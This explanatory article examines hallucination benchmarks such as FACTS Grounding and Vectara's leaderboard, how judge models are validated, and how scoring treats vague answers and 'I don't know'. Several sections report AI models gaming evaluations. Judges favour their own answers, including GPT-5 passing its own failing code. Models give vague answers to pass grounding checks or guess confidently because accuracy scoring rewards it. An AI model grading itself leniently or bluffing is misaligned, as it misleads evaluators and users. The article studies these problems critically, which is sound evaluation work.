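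Jacovi and colleagues also argue that pretraining on a document doesn't teach a model to keep to it, which is the skill they measure. It might even make the model more likely to add things from memory. But the judge sees only the finished answer. If a model remembers a fact that is also in the document, the answer passes whether or not the model read that part of the document. Only a document that contradicts the model's memory, like the 2019 report on the Eiffel Tower, can show which of the two the model relied on. The argument also covers only pretraining, and developers can train a model to keep to documents later.

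Their last argument is that all leading models have trained on large amounts of web text, so none has an unfair advantage. This is the weakest of the three. Training data and cutoff dates differ between models, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge for their search test. Even if the advantage were equal, so that the ranking was fair, every score could still be higher than it would be on documents the models had never seen, such as a company's internal reports. A fairly simple test would be to write similar requests about documents published after the models' cutoff dates and see whether the scores fall.

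### Why the scores fell between versions

The best score on FACTS Grounding was 83.6% in December 2024 and 74.2% a year later. The score fell because Cheng and colleagues had changed the judges, not because the models had become worse at reading documents.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,719 | The same 1,719 |
| Judges | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 |
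| Judge prompt | The best of seven templates for each judge | A slightly modified prompt |
| Highest score in the paper | 83.6% (Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental) | 74.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Lowest score in the paper | 61.7% (o1-preview) | 29.3% (o4 mini) |

The two papers have no model in common, but Gemini 2.5 Pro allows a rough comparison. Google DeepMind reported 87.8% for a preview of it under version 1, almost 14 points above the later model's score under version 2. The tasks were the same, and any small difference between the two models is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Most of it probably comes from the grading.

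Old scores can't be converted reliably by subtracting 14 points from each. The new judges may be much harder on one model's style of answer than on another's, and a stricter judge would lower a model's score less if the model makes few unsupported claims. A proper comparison would require the same judges to grade both the old and new answers.

Scores within version 2 can be compared with each other, and some newer models surprisingly scored lower than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro led the memory and search tests but scored 69.0% on documents, five points below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a margin of error of about two points either way for each model. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, far below GPT-5's 69.6%. The newer models may write longer answers or add more of their own knowledge, but it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

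Small models did relatively well. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9%, level with Gemini 3 Pro, although it trailed it by 46 points on the memory questions. This makes sense because the document supplies the facts that a model would otherwise need to have stored.

Progress since then looks modest. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.2 led the leaderboard with 76.2%. That is two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, a difference within the margin of error.

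### Summaries, marked passages and difficult cases

Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, runs a narrower test in which models only write summaries. The test's current version has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, about half of them simple and half complex. The simple texts include a news article about panic attacks, and the complex ones include a manual that explains how a chip's pins determine its start-up mode. Vectara instructs the models not to infer anything or use their own knowledge, and to keep each summary within 20% of the article's length.

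Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that do. Vectara leaves refusals out of this rate and reports them separately.

In late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. CodingFleet (2026) lists May 2026 rates of 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. As in FACTS Grounding, larger or newer models are not reliably better at keeping to a text. Rates also tended to rise with article length, which is another reason not to apply results from short documents to long ones.

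Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% is hard to compare with the 31% it lost on FACTS Grounding. Both tests give one verdict per answer but differ in almost everything else. A short summary contains fewer claims that could fail, and the tests use different judges and have different rules for unhelpful answers.

Vectara's rates also depend on a detector that the company sells, so it is useful to compare detectors with human readers, which researchers can do with RAGTruth, a dataset from 2024. Annotators read summaries, replies to questions and descriptions of structured data by six models, and marked every passage that conflicted with the source or lacked support in it. Because the annotators marked the exact words, researchers can count the errors in an answer or, as Agnimo and colleagues did, fail any answer that contains one.

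Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* (2026) lists results for several detectors on a related dataset. The detector listed under Vectara wrongly flagged no answers but found only 27% of those with hallucinations. The best overall, RT4CHART, found 72%, and about 15% of the answers it flagged had no hallucinations. If the detector used for Vectara's leaderboard misses nearly as many as the listed one, the true hallucination rates are well above the published ones. However, Vectara has released more than one detector, and Wizwand doesn't specify which one it lists.

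Agnimo and colleagues tested whether a model's own uncertainty reveals its unsupported claims, which would make a separate detector unnecessary. They tried 46 measures of uncertainty on RAGTruth and three tests of knowledge, including LongWiki. The measures included some based on the probabilities of the words in an answer and others based on how much the answer changes when the model writes it again. The link with hallucination varied widely between tasks and models and was often weak. They used three small, older models, so the result may not hold for current ones, but it is a reason not to assume that a confident answer is grounded.

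FaithBench contains difficult cases: summaries by ten models that popular detectors disagreed about, labelled by human experts. A hallucination rate measured on these cases would be a poor guide to ordinary summaries, so FaithBench is mainly useful for testing detectors. Vectara researchers used it to develop a judge called FaithJudge, which they describe in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Before grading an answer, FaithJudge is given other models' answers based on the same source, with errors marked by people. These examples show where models tend to make mistakes with that particular source. However, people have to annotate several answers for every new source.

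The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the resulting leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Flash also came second of 15 models in FACTS Grounding, where it was one of the two judges. Its low hallucination rate under a different judge suggests that it keeps to documents fairly well and that its FACTS result is not due only to lenient self-grading.

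## How far can judge models be trusted?

Judge models decide every score in the FACTS suite, so their mistakes affect the scores. In a comparison with human labels, both current document judges made more mistakes than a judge that passes every answer would. They are still far more useful than such a judge, so counting mistakes is a poor way to assess a judge.

### Validating a judge

To validate a judge, researchers ask people to label a set of answers as good or bad, run the judge on the same answers and compare the verdicts. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match. Accuracy is misleading when most of the answers are good. If 90 out of 100 answers are good, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate, but it would give every model a perfect score.

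This problem came up when Jacovi and colleagues chose the prompts for their original document judges. They tested seven prompts on about 400 labelled answers, of which people had accepted about 85%. With one prompt, GPT-4o was 83.7% accurate even though it passed 61 of the 62 ungrounded answers. With another, it was clearly a better judge because it passed only 20 of them, although its accuracy was lower, at 80.5%. (These counts are calculated from the published percentages.)

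Precision and recall describe a judge's mistakes in more detail:

precision = good answers the judge passed ÷ all answers the judge passed

recall = good answers the judge passed ÷ all good answers

For bad answers, precision is the share of answers the judge failed that people also failed, and recall is the share of bad answers that the judge failed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for good and bad answers. A judge that passes everything has an F1 of zero for bad answers, so its macro F1 can't be higher than 50, however rare bad answers are. Jacovi and colleagues therefore used macro F1 to choose their prompts.

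Macro F1 still depends on the mix of good and bad answers in the test. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a measure that does not depend on this mix, balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good answers passed and the share of bad answers caught. They simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked models best 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro F1 and 68% for plain accuracy. Macro F1 is a reasonable choice, but not the best.

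### The judges in the four settings

| Setting | Judge | What the judge compares | Published check against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | A prompted judge model | A free-text answer with a rubric | Macro F1 of 72.3 for coverage and 78.2 for no-contradiction |
| Parametric | Gemini 2.5 Pro, average of three grades | A short answer with a gold answer | None, but a mixed panel gave the same ranking |
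| Search | Gemini 2.0 Flash | A short answer with a gold answer | None |
| Grounding | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, averaged | A long answer with a document | Macro F1 of 65.3 and 65.2 |

Cheng and colleagues say the memory judge is highly accurate but give no figure. The omission matters less than it would for documents, because short answers are much easier to grade. For the question about Kevin Abstract's hometown, the judge only has to check whether the chatbot named Corpus Christi, without knowing anything about the rapper.

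To grade a long answer about a document, a judge has to check every sentence against a text that may run to thousands of words, assess whether the text supports each paraphrase, and detect claims the text doesn't mention at all. A single mistake can change the verdict. If a judge wrongly flags just 1% of supported sentences, and these errors are independent, it will fail 18% of fully supported answers that are 20 sentences long.

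The image test is in between, because the answers are long but the judge has a list of facts to check them against. Its judge tends to be too strict. It passed only 64% of the answers that people said covered the essential facts, and rejected 83% of those that didn't. When checking for contradictions, it passed 82% of the answers without any and rejected 78% of the answers that had them.

If the errors in the two verdicts were independent, a model that gave only flawless answers would pass both about 53% of the time (0.64 × 0.82), which would make the best score of 46.9% much more impressive. But at these rates a model that covered every essential fact would get 64% on coverage, and Gemini 3 Pro got 68.4%, so the rates can't hold for every model and 53% is not a real ceiling. The validation still suggests that image scores are too low, because the published rates imply that people passed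 about 56% of the validation answers on coverage and the judge only about 44%.

### The document judges and 320 human labels

Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judge models for document-based answers with human labels on 320 answers. Their published percentages imply that people labeled 252 answers grounded and 68 ungrounded. The table shows how many answers in each group each judge passed. The last row is a hypothetical judge that passes everything.

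| Judge | Grounded answers passed (of 252) | Ungrounded answers passed (of 68) | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 35 | 75.9% | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 22 | 71.6% | 65.2 |
| Passes everything | 252 | 68 | 78.8% | 44.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the ungrounded answers, and GPT-5 missed about a third. GPT-5 also rejected more answers that people had accepted (69, versus 42 for Flash). The two judges have the same macro F1, but GPT-5 has higher balanced accuracy (70% versus 66%).

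People had accepted most of the answers that each judge failed. Flash failed 75 answers, of which 33 were ungrounded, and GPT-5 failed 115, of which 46 were ungrounded. A developer who treats every failed answer as a hallucination would therefore be wrong more than half the time, at least on answers like these. A fail still provides some information, because 44% of the answers that Flash failed were ungrounded, compared with 21% of the whole set.

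The new judges are still a large improvement. Cheng and colleagues also ran the three original judges on the same 320 answers. On average, the original judges passed 89% of the grounded answers and 76% of the ungrounded ones, so they barely distinguished between them. The new pair passed 78% of the grounded answers and 42% of the ungrounded ones.

This also helps explain why scores fell so much between versions of the benchmark. People accepted 79% of these 320 answers. The original judges' score for them would have been too high, at 86%, and the new judges' score too low, at 70%. That 16-point difference is close to the drop of almost 14 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

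### What the errors would do to a model's score

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's mistakes change a score. A model's measured score includes the good answers that the judge passes and the bad ones that it passes by mistake:

measured score = true share of good answers × share of good answers passed + true share of bad answers × share of bad answers passed

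The following calculation is not in the FACTS paper. It puts the average rates of the two document judges into this formula and assumes that they hold for every model:

measured score = 42% + 36% × true share of grounded answers

A model whose answers were all grounded would score about 78%, and a model with no grounded answers would score about 42%. Differences between models would shrink to roughly a third of their true size, so a real lead of 10 points would appear as 3.6. Scores would be too high for models with fewer than about 66% of their answers grounded and too low for the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74.2%, for example, would mean that about 90% of its answers were grounded.

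The assumption fails for some models on the leaderboard. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and o4 mini 29.3%, both below the supposed minimum of 42%. The formula would give o3 a negative share of grounded answers.

The eligibility rule, which counts an answer as inaccurate if it doesn't address the request, may be part of the explanation. But in the first version of the benchmark, this lowered scores by only 1% to 5%. If half of o3's answers were grounded, the formula would predict a score of 60%, and the rule would have to lower that by 24 points. The minimum is also uncertain by around 10 points either way, because it is based on only 68 ungrounded answers. But even a minimum of 36% would imply that o3 never gave a grounded answer, which is hard to believe.

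More likely, the judges' error rates depend on which model's answers they are grading. An answer with five unsupported claims gives a judge five chances to notice one, so judges would wrongly pass a smaller share of the ungrounded answers from a model that adds a lot of outside information. The original judges' error rates also varied with the answers they graded. They passed about 45% of the ungrounded answers in the first validation and 76% in the second.

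Fiedler (2026) measured this kind of variation directly in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He had judges mark answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. For each model, he calculated the share of correct answers the judge passed minus the share of wrong answers it passed, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell them apart. In mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 got 0.64 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.67 on Qwen 2.5's. In biology, it got 0.18 and 0.53. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

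*Verify with Caution* (2025) reports a similar problem with automatic checks of claims against documents, which misestimated accuracy by different amounts for different systems. So the formula can show how large the effect of judge errors could be, but correcting the FACTS leaderboard would require human labels for a sample of each model's answers.

### How much depends on the judge's prompt

The prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge. Cheng and colleagues changed the prompt slightly for version 2 of FACTS Grounding. GPT-5 passed 283 of the 320 answers (88%) with the old prompt and 205 (64%) with the new one, while people accepted 79%. With the new prompt, GPT-5 caught 46 ungrounded answers instead of 19, but it also wrongly failed 69 grounded ones instead of 18.

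The seven prompts that Jacovi and colleagues tried gave even more varied results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly failed 1% of the grounded answers with one prompt and 49% with another, which included an instruction to double-check. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did best with the same prompt, and Claude did best with a different one. Because Jacovi and colleagues chose each judge's best prompt using the same answers they used to measure it, the results for those prompts probably make the judges look slightly better than they are.

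When GPT-4o missed 61 of 62 ungrounded answers, it was using a prompt adapted from SimpleQA, which allows extra details as long as they don't contradict the gold answer. On a document task, however, the judge is supposed to catch extra details.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite mistake. They had three small models answer 300 questions that came with short reference answers, and a person labeled all 900 answers as factually correct or not. They then ran seven judges with different prompts. One prompt asked whether the reference supported the whole answer, while another asked whether the answer contained a contradiction or a false claim. An answer that gives the right city and adds its correct population fails under the first prompt and passes under the second.

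GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than the ones it judged, did badly with the first prompt. It wrongly flagged 110 of the 300 answers by Llama 3, but missed only one error. With the second prompt, it wrongly flagged 20 and missed 13. Its agreement with the person, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.31 to 0.78. (Kappa is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree.) Two people who labelled the same answers independently reached 0.81.

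Claude Opus 4.7 was much less affected. On the same answers, its kappa was 0.71 with the first prompt and 0.76 with the second, presumably because it applied the first one more loosely. Valjakka and colleagues also varied the length and structure of the prompts separately from the standard they set, and only the standard made a clear difference. This helps benchmark makers, who can state the right standard in a sentence or two. It also means the memory and search judges are reliable only if their prompts allow correct extra details, as SimpleQA's does.

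Showing a judge examples can also improve it. FaithJudge, which is given other models' answers to the same task with errors marked by people, did much better than judges given only a general prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compares the two approaches on FaithBench, the set of difficult summaries. With a prompt from FACTS Grounding, o3-mini had a balanced accuracy of 69% and a macro F1 of 61. When it was used as FaithJudge, these rose to 84% and 82.

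The comparison leaves out summaries that people labelled borderline, so the results on all summaries would be lower. Applying the method to FACTS Grounding would mean marking errors in several answers for each of its 1,719 documents, which is a lot of work but would only have to be done once.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

In the first version of FACTS Grounding, the three judge models were also ranked on the leaderboard. Jacovi and colleagues found that the judges rated their own answers an average of 3.23 percentage points higher than those of other models, a tendency called self-preference.

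A judge's own answers may be better, so the figure doesn't prove bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises this kind of comparison for confusing bias with a real difference in quality. A fairer test compares how different judges rate the same answers.

The published scores for version 1 allow a rough test of this kind. GPT-4o, the strictest judge, scored other models about 13 points lower on average than the other two judges did, but it scored itself only 9 points lower, an advantage of about 4 points. By the same calculation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored itself by about 3 points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't favor itself. These estimates are loose because there is only one model per judge and each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points. They suggest that self-preference was real but modest, and that averaging the three judges' scores cut its effect on a model's final score to about a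 point.

Newer models also favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was almost three places.

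Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding names doesn't solve the problem. Ansari and colleagues suggest that models respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning rather than to their own name.

Rankings may exaggerate how much a judge's preference for its own answers would affect a leaderboard that uses pass or fail verdicts. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers about two places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. A strict judge can favour its own answers and still give them low marks. The doctors' review of the answers is incomplete, so it isn't clear whose rankings are closer to expert opinion.

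A judge model can favor its own answers even when a checklist leaves less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can verify, such as whether code passes a given test. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code criteria correctly. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to mistakenly mark it as passing if the code was its own. The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 made very few mistakes with other models' code.

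On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations with rubrics written by people, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference on criteria about accuracy than on those about communication or emergency referrals. This suggests that factuality tests are less exposed to self-preference than tests of general quality. But in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), all the judges of image-based answers showed some self-preference, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was relatively strong.

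Judges may also favour other models from the same company. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT judges tended to do so even after controlling for the quality of the answers. This is a small problem for version 2 of FACTS Grounding, which no longer uses Anthropic's model as a judge. If its judges have this bias, Gemini and GPT models now have a small advantage over Claude and Grok. The bias is unlikely to explain the whole ranking, because o3 and o4 mini come from the same company as GPT-5 and got the two lowest scores.

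### One judge or several

Cheng and colleagues use two judges for answers from documents, to reduce the effect of either one's bias. For answers from memory they use only Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it is also on the leaderboard. A mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 ranked the models in the same order, so they kept the single judge.

Using a single judge is sensible for short answers. A judge has little room for favouritism when it only has to check for the name of a city, and one judge is cheaper and easier to maintain than a panel. Taking three grades from the same model also evens out random variation, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the model makes consistently. An unchanged ranking doesn't guarantee unchanged scores either, since a panel that graded every model more strictly would produce the same order.

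A panel of judge models helps most when its members make different mistakes, but models often make the same ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine judges that labelled 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Statistically, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

Adding weaker judges to a strong one can reduce accuracy. On FaithBench, the best single FaithJudge model had a balanced accuracy of 84%, while a majority vote among four models, including that one, reached 80%. Pombal and colleagues had better results with a panel of five judges from different companies. The panel was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained.

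Both document judges in FACTS Grounding failed many answers that people had accepted. Averaging their scores can't cancel out this shared error, but it can reduce self-preference, because GPT-5's verdicts make up only half of its own score. If GPT-5 favoured its own answers by 4 points, as GPT-4o seems to have done, its final score would rise by 2 points, which is about the margin of error.

### When people disagree

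Validation treats the human labels as correct, but people make mistakes, and some cases have no clear answer. FaithBench has a separate label for details in a summary that are not in the article but are generally known to be true. Its annotators considered such details harmless. FaithJudge accepted 50 summaries with this label and flagged 34. Under the strict rule in FACTS Grounding, they should all fail unless the added knowledge is trivial, and people can reasonably disagree about what is trivial.

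In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), models picked out suspicious labels in fact-checking benchmarks, and pairs of annotators reviewed those cases. The annotators agreed on only 52% of them. These cases were unusually doubtful, so people would agree much more often on ordinary ones.

Long documents make the task harder. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces a benchmark whose labels closely follow those of FACTS Grounding. Two people labelled each sentence, and if they disagreed, the researchers brought in more, up to six in total. The researchers suspected that the long texts were especially difficult for the annotators.

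A judge may be right when the human label is wrong. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini check summaries from two older datasets. They then reviewed cases where the models and the original labels didn't all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in one dataset and 87% in the other. In the first dataset, using the revised labels raised Gemini's accuracy from 88% to 96%.

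These results probably overstate how often the models were right. The two reviewers were authors of the paper, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding, which may have persuaded them. They also agreed with each other on only 83% to 88% of the cases before discussing them. Reviewers who saw only the article and the summary would have given stronger evidence.

The same doubt applies to the 320 answers from FACTS Grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 42 answers that people had accepted, and some of these may contain an unsupported claim that they missed. If half of them did, Flash's accuracy would be 82% instead of 76%, and it would do better than a judge that passes everything. A second group of people could settle this by checking the 42 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

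## How should scoring treat evasive answers and "I don't know"?

A chatbot can avoid errors by giving an answer too vague to be called false, or by admitting that it doesn't know. Users who are told "I don't know" can look elsewhere, while a vague answer may leave them thinking they have learned something. The FACTS suite gives vague answers no credit. It is harder to decide how much credit an honest admission should get.

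### Vague answers and the eligibility rule

An answer in FACTS Grounding fails if it contains one unsupported claim, so the safest strategy would be to claim as little as possible. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies a research report on renewable energy and asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy. The chatbot replies in one sentence that wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, but "it has some challenges too". The answer is grounded, because the report supports it, but it is useless because it leaves out details such as the cost, the limits on where turbines can go and the effects on wildlife.

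The eligibility rule is meant to catch such answers. An answer that doesn't properly address the request counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports every word.

Judge models apply the rule too. Each judge receives the user's request, the answer being tested and a baseline answer for comparison. It lists the instructions in the request, including implied ones, ranks them by importance and checks whether both answers follow them. It then reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. In version 1 of the benchmark, an answer was ineligible only if all three judges found major issues. Jacovi and colleagues wanted the score to remain mostly a measure of grounding, with only the worst answers removed.

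The rule lowered scores by a reported 1% to 5%. In the published averages, the loss ranged from 0.4 points for o1-preview to 2.9 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which fell from first place to second behind Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which lost 2.0 points. But the two models were less than a point apart before and after, and the margin of error was almost two points, so the swap is weak evidence that either model was better.

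### How many vague answers the judges catch

Jacovi and colleagues tested the eligibility judges on 450 labelled answers, and the judges did poorly. The best macro F1 was 60.9, while a judge that called every answer eligible would score 40.

The judges missed 63% to 81% of the answers in one of the two groups, which must have been the ineligible answers. Jacovi and colleagues don't state which group it was, but their error rates fit only if it contained 150 of the 450 answers. If those 150 were the eligible answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have accepted only 37% of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro 26% and GPT-4o 19%. Even if no two judges accepted the same answer, together they would have accepted only 83%, so all three would have rejected at least 17%. Scores on the leaderboard would then have fallen by much more than they did.

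| Judge | Ineligible answers caught (of 150) | Eligible answers wrongly flagged (of 300) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56 | 49 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39 | 37 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 16 | 55.2 |

Since all three judges have to agree, the rule can't catch more ineligible answers than GPT-4o catches alone, so at least 121 of the 150 would have got through. It would have wrongly disqualified at most 16 of the 300 eligible answers, though. The rule is reasonable for a benchmark about grounding, but a developer could probably still gain points by making a model's answers slightly vaguer.

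The judges also saw only the request, not the document. Jacovi and colleagues tried including the document in the prompt, but the judges then missed even more of the ineligible answers (Gemini missed 92% instead of 74%), so the researchers left it out. Without the document, a judge can flag "some challenges" as vague, but it can't detect that an answer with two specific disadvantages omits the three that the report presents as most important.

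It also can't distinguish a true "the document doesn't say" from an excuse. This hardly matters in FACTS Grounding, because the annotators wrote requests that the document can answer. But for the same reason, the benchmark doesn't test whether a model will report that a document lacks the answer, which a lawyer searching a contract would want to know.

Cheng and colleagues kept the eligibility rule in version 2 and used the new grounding judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, to apply it. They published no accuracy figures for this part of the grading.

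### Vague answers about images

The coverage verdict serves the same purpose in the image test, and probably works better, because people listed in advance the facts an answer must contain. Its judge had a macro F1 of 72, although this was measured on different answers.

Coverage changes the ranking considerably. If Cheng and colleagues had counted only contradictions, GPT-5 mini would have come first with 65.1%, and three other GPT models would have finished ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. With coverage included, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads and GPT-5 mini is fifth. An answer can be specific and still miss an essential fact, so the GPT models weren't necessarily being evasive. But a score based only on contradictions would have favoured models that say less.

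A checklist of required facts has the opposite weakness, because an answer can include them all and still make false claims that nobody checks. Artificial Analysis dealt with this in its version of a legal benchmark by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Since version 1.1, graders also compare each piece of work with its source documents. Work that meets every item on the checklist gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

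### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

An explicit "I don't know" is much easier to detect than a vague answer, at least when the question has a short answer. The hard part is deciding how many points to give it.

Plain accuracy gives "I don't know" no credit, the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a model is only 5% sure of its best guess on each of 100 questions. If it guesses every time, it will get about five right and 95 wrong, for an accuracy of about 5%. If it declines every time, its accuracy is 0%, so it scores better by guessing because the false answers don't lower its score.

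Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds for any question marked simply right or wrong. Some answer must be right, so whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one has a better than zero chance of earning the point, while declining has none. OpenAI published their paper in September 2025, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

Two small OpenAI models illustrate the problem. On SimpleQA, o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini, although more than three quarters of its answers are wrong and GPT-5 mini makes far fewer errors. Similarly, on FACTS Parametric, o4-mini answered 20.4% of the questions correctly and 69% incorrectly, while GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and 16% incorrectly. GPT-5 mini ranks lower even though most people would rather ask it.

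Kalai and colleagues argue that this affects how models behave, because developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, training methods and models. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Making a model more willing to say "I don't know" will therefore usually lower its scores. Adding a separate hallucination benchmark won't help much if all the well-known benchmarks still reward guessing.

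Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions have no answer a model could find, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. Even as models get better, scoring by accuracy will still reward guessing on those questions.

### Making errors cost something

The usual remedy is to take off points for wrong answers, as some exams do. Kalai and colleagues give a rule that sets the penalty for any level of confidence one might want to require. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and an error costs t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

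p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t),

which is greater than zero exactly when p is greater than t.

With a threshold of 75%, for example, an error loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should decline.

Other measures have thresholds too, even if nobody chose them deliberately. These can be worked out from the formulas.

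| Measure | Answering raises the score if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% |
| F1 | Half the model's current F1 |
| One point lost per error | 50% |
| Three points lost per error | 75% |
| Nine points lost per error | 90% |
| Attempted accuracy | The model's current attempted accuracy |

FACTS reports F1 next to accuracy. F1 is twice the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions plus the number attempted. Attempting one more question, with probability p of being correct, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. On the memory questions, Gemini 3 Pro has an F1 of 77, so answering raises its score when the chance of being correct is above about 39%. For GPT-5 mini, with an F1 of 24, the threshold is 12%. F1 therefore discourages wild guesses, but it discourages them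 least in the models with the lowest scores, which is backwards if the aim is to protect users.

Attempted accuracy errs in the other direction, because a model can always raise it by dropping the answers it is least sure of.

No single threshold suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. A model that is right 70% of the time may be good enough for a student revising for a quiz, but not for an engineer checking the lift.

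### Telling the model what an error costs

If a benchmark deducts points for errors without telling the model, the model may look reckless only because it answered as if errors carried no penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. For instance, the question might include a note that a wrong answer loses a point, so the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure.

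They tested the idea with a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answers the same question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If the answers agree, it gives the first one; otherwise it declines to answer. They tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of late 2025.

The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention the scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

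| Model | Correct | Correct with the check | Wrong | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the first three models' wrong answers. It also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave the check out.

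With an open rubric, the check raised every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. The comparison at zero is a little generous because it used a different method. The instructions there said never to decline, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining when the answers disagreed. Accuracy then rose by one or two points.

Simply stating the penalty also helped. When each error lost one point and there was no check, Grok 4 scored 0.02 per question if the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 if it did. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The models can evidently identify, at least partly, which of their answers are doubtful, and will withhold those answers when told that errors lose points.

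When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. They declined more often as the threshold rose, but they remained much too confident.

### Does the scoring really cause the guessing?

The experiment shows that a useful safeguard can look good or bad depending on the scoring rule. It doesn't show that developers would adopt the safeguard if the rule changed, or that accuracy scores are the main reason models bluff today. Developers can evidently resist the pressure from these scores, since several companies released cautious models while most leaderboards still ranked by accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, declined 82% of the questions in *SimpleQA Verified* when it wasn't told to guess.

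Another practical problem, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users rarely say how confident they want a chatbot to be. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. It would then score very well on open rubrics, but its users would notice no difference. Ordinary questions with a hidden penalty are closer to real use, even if they are less fair to the model.

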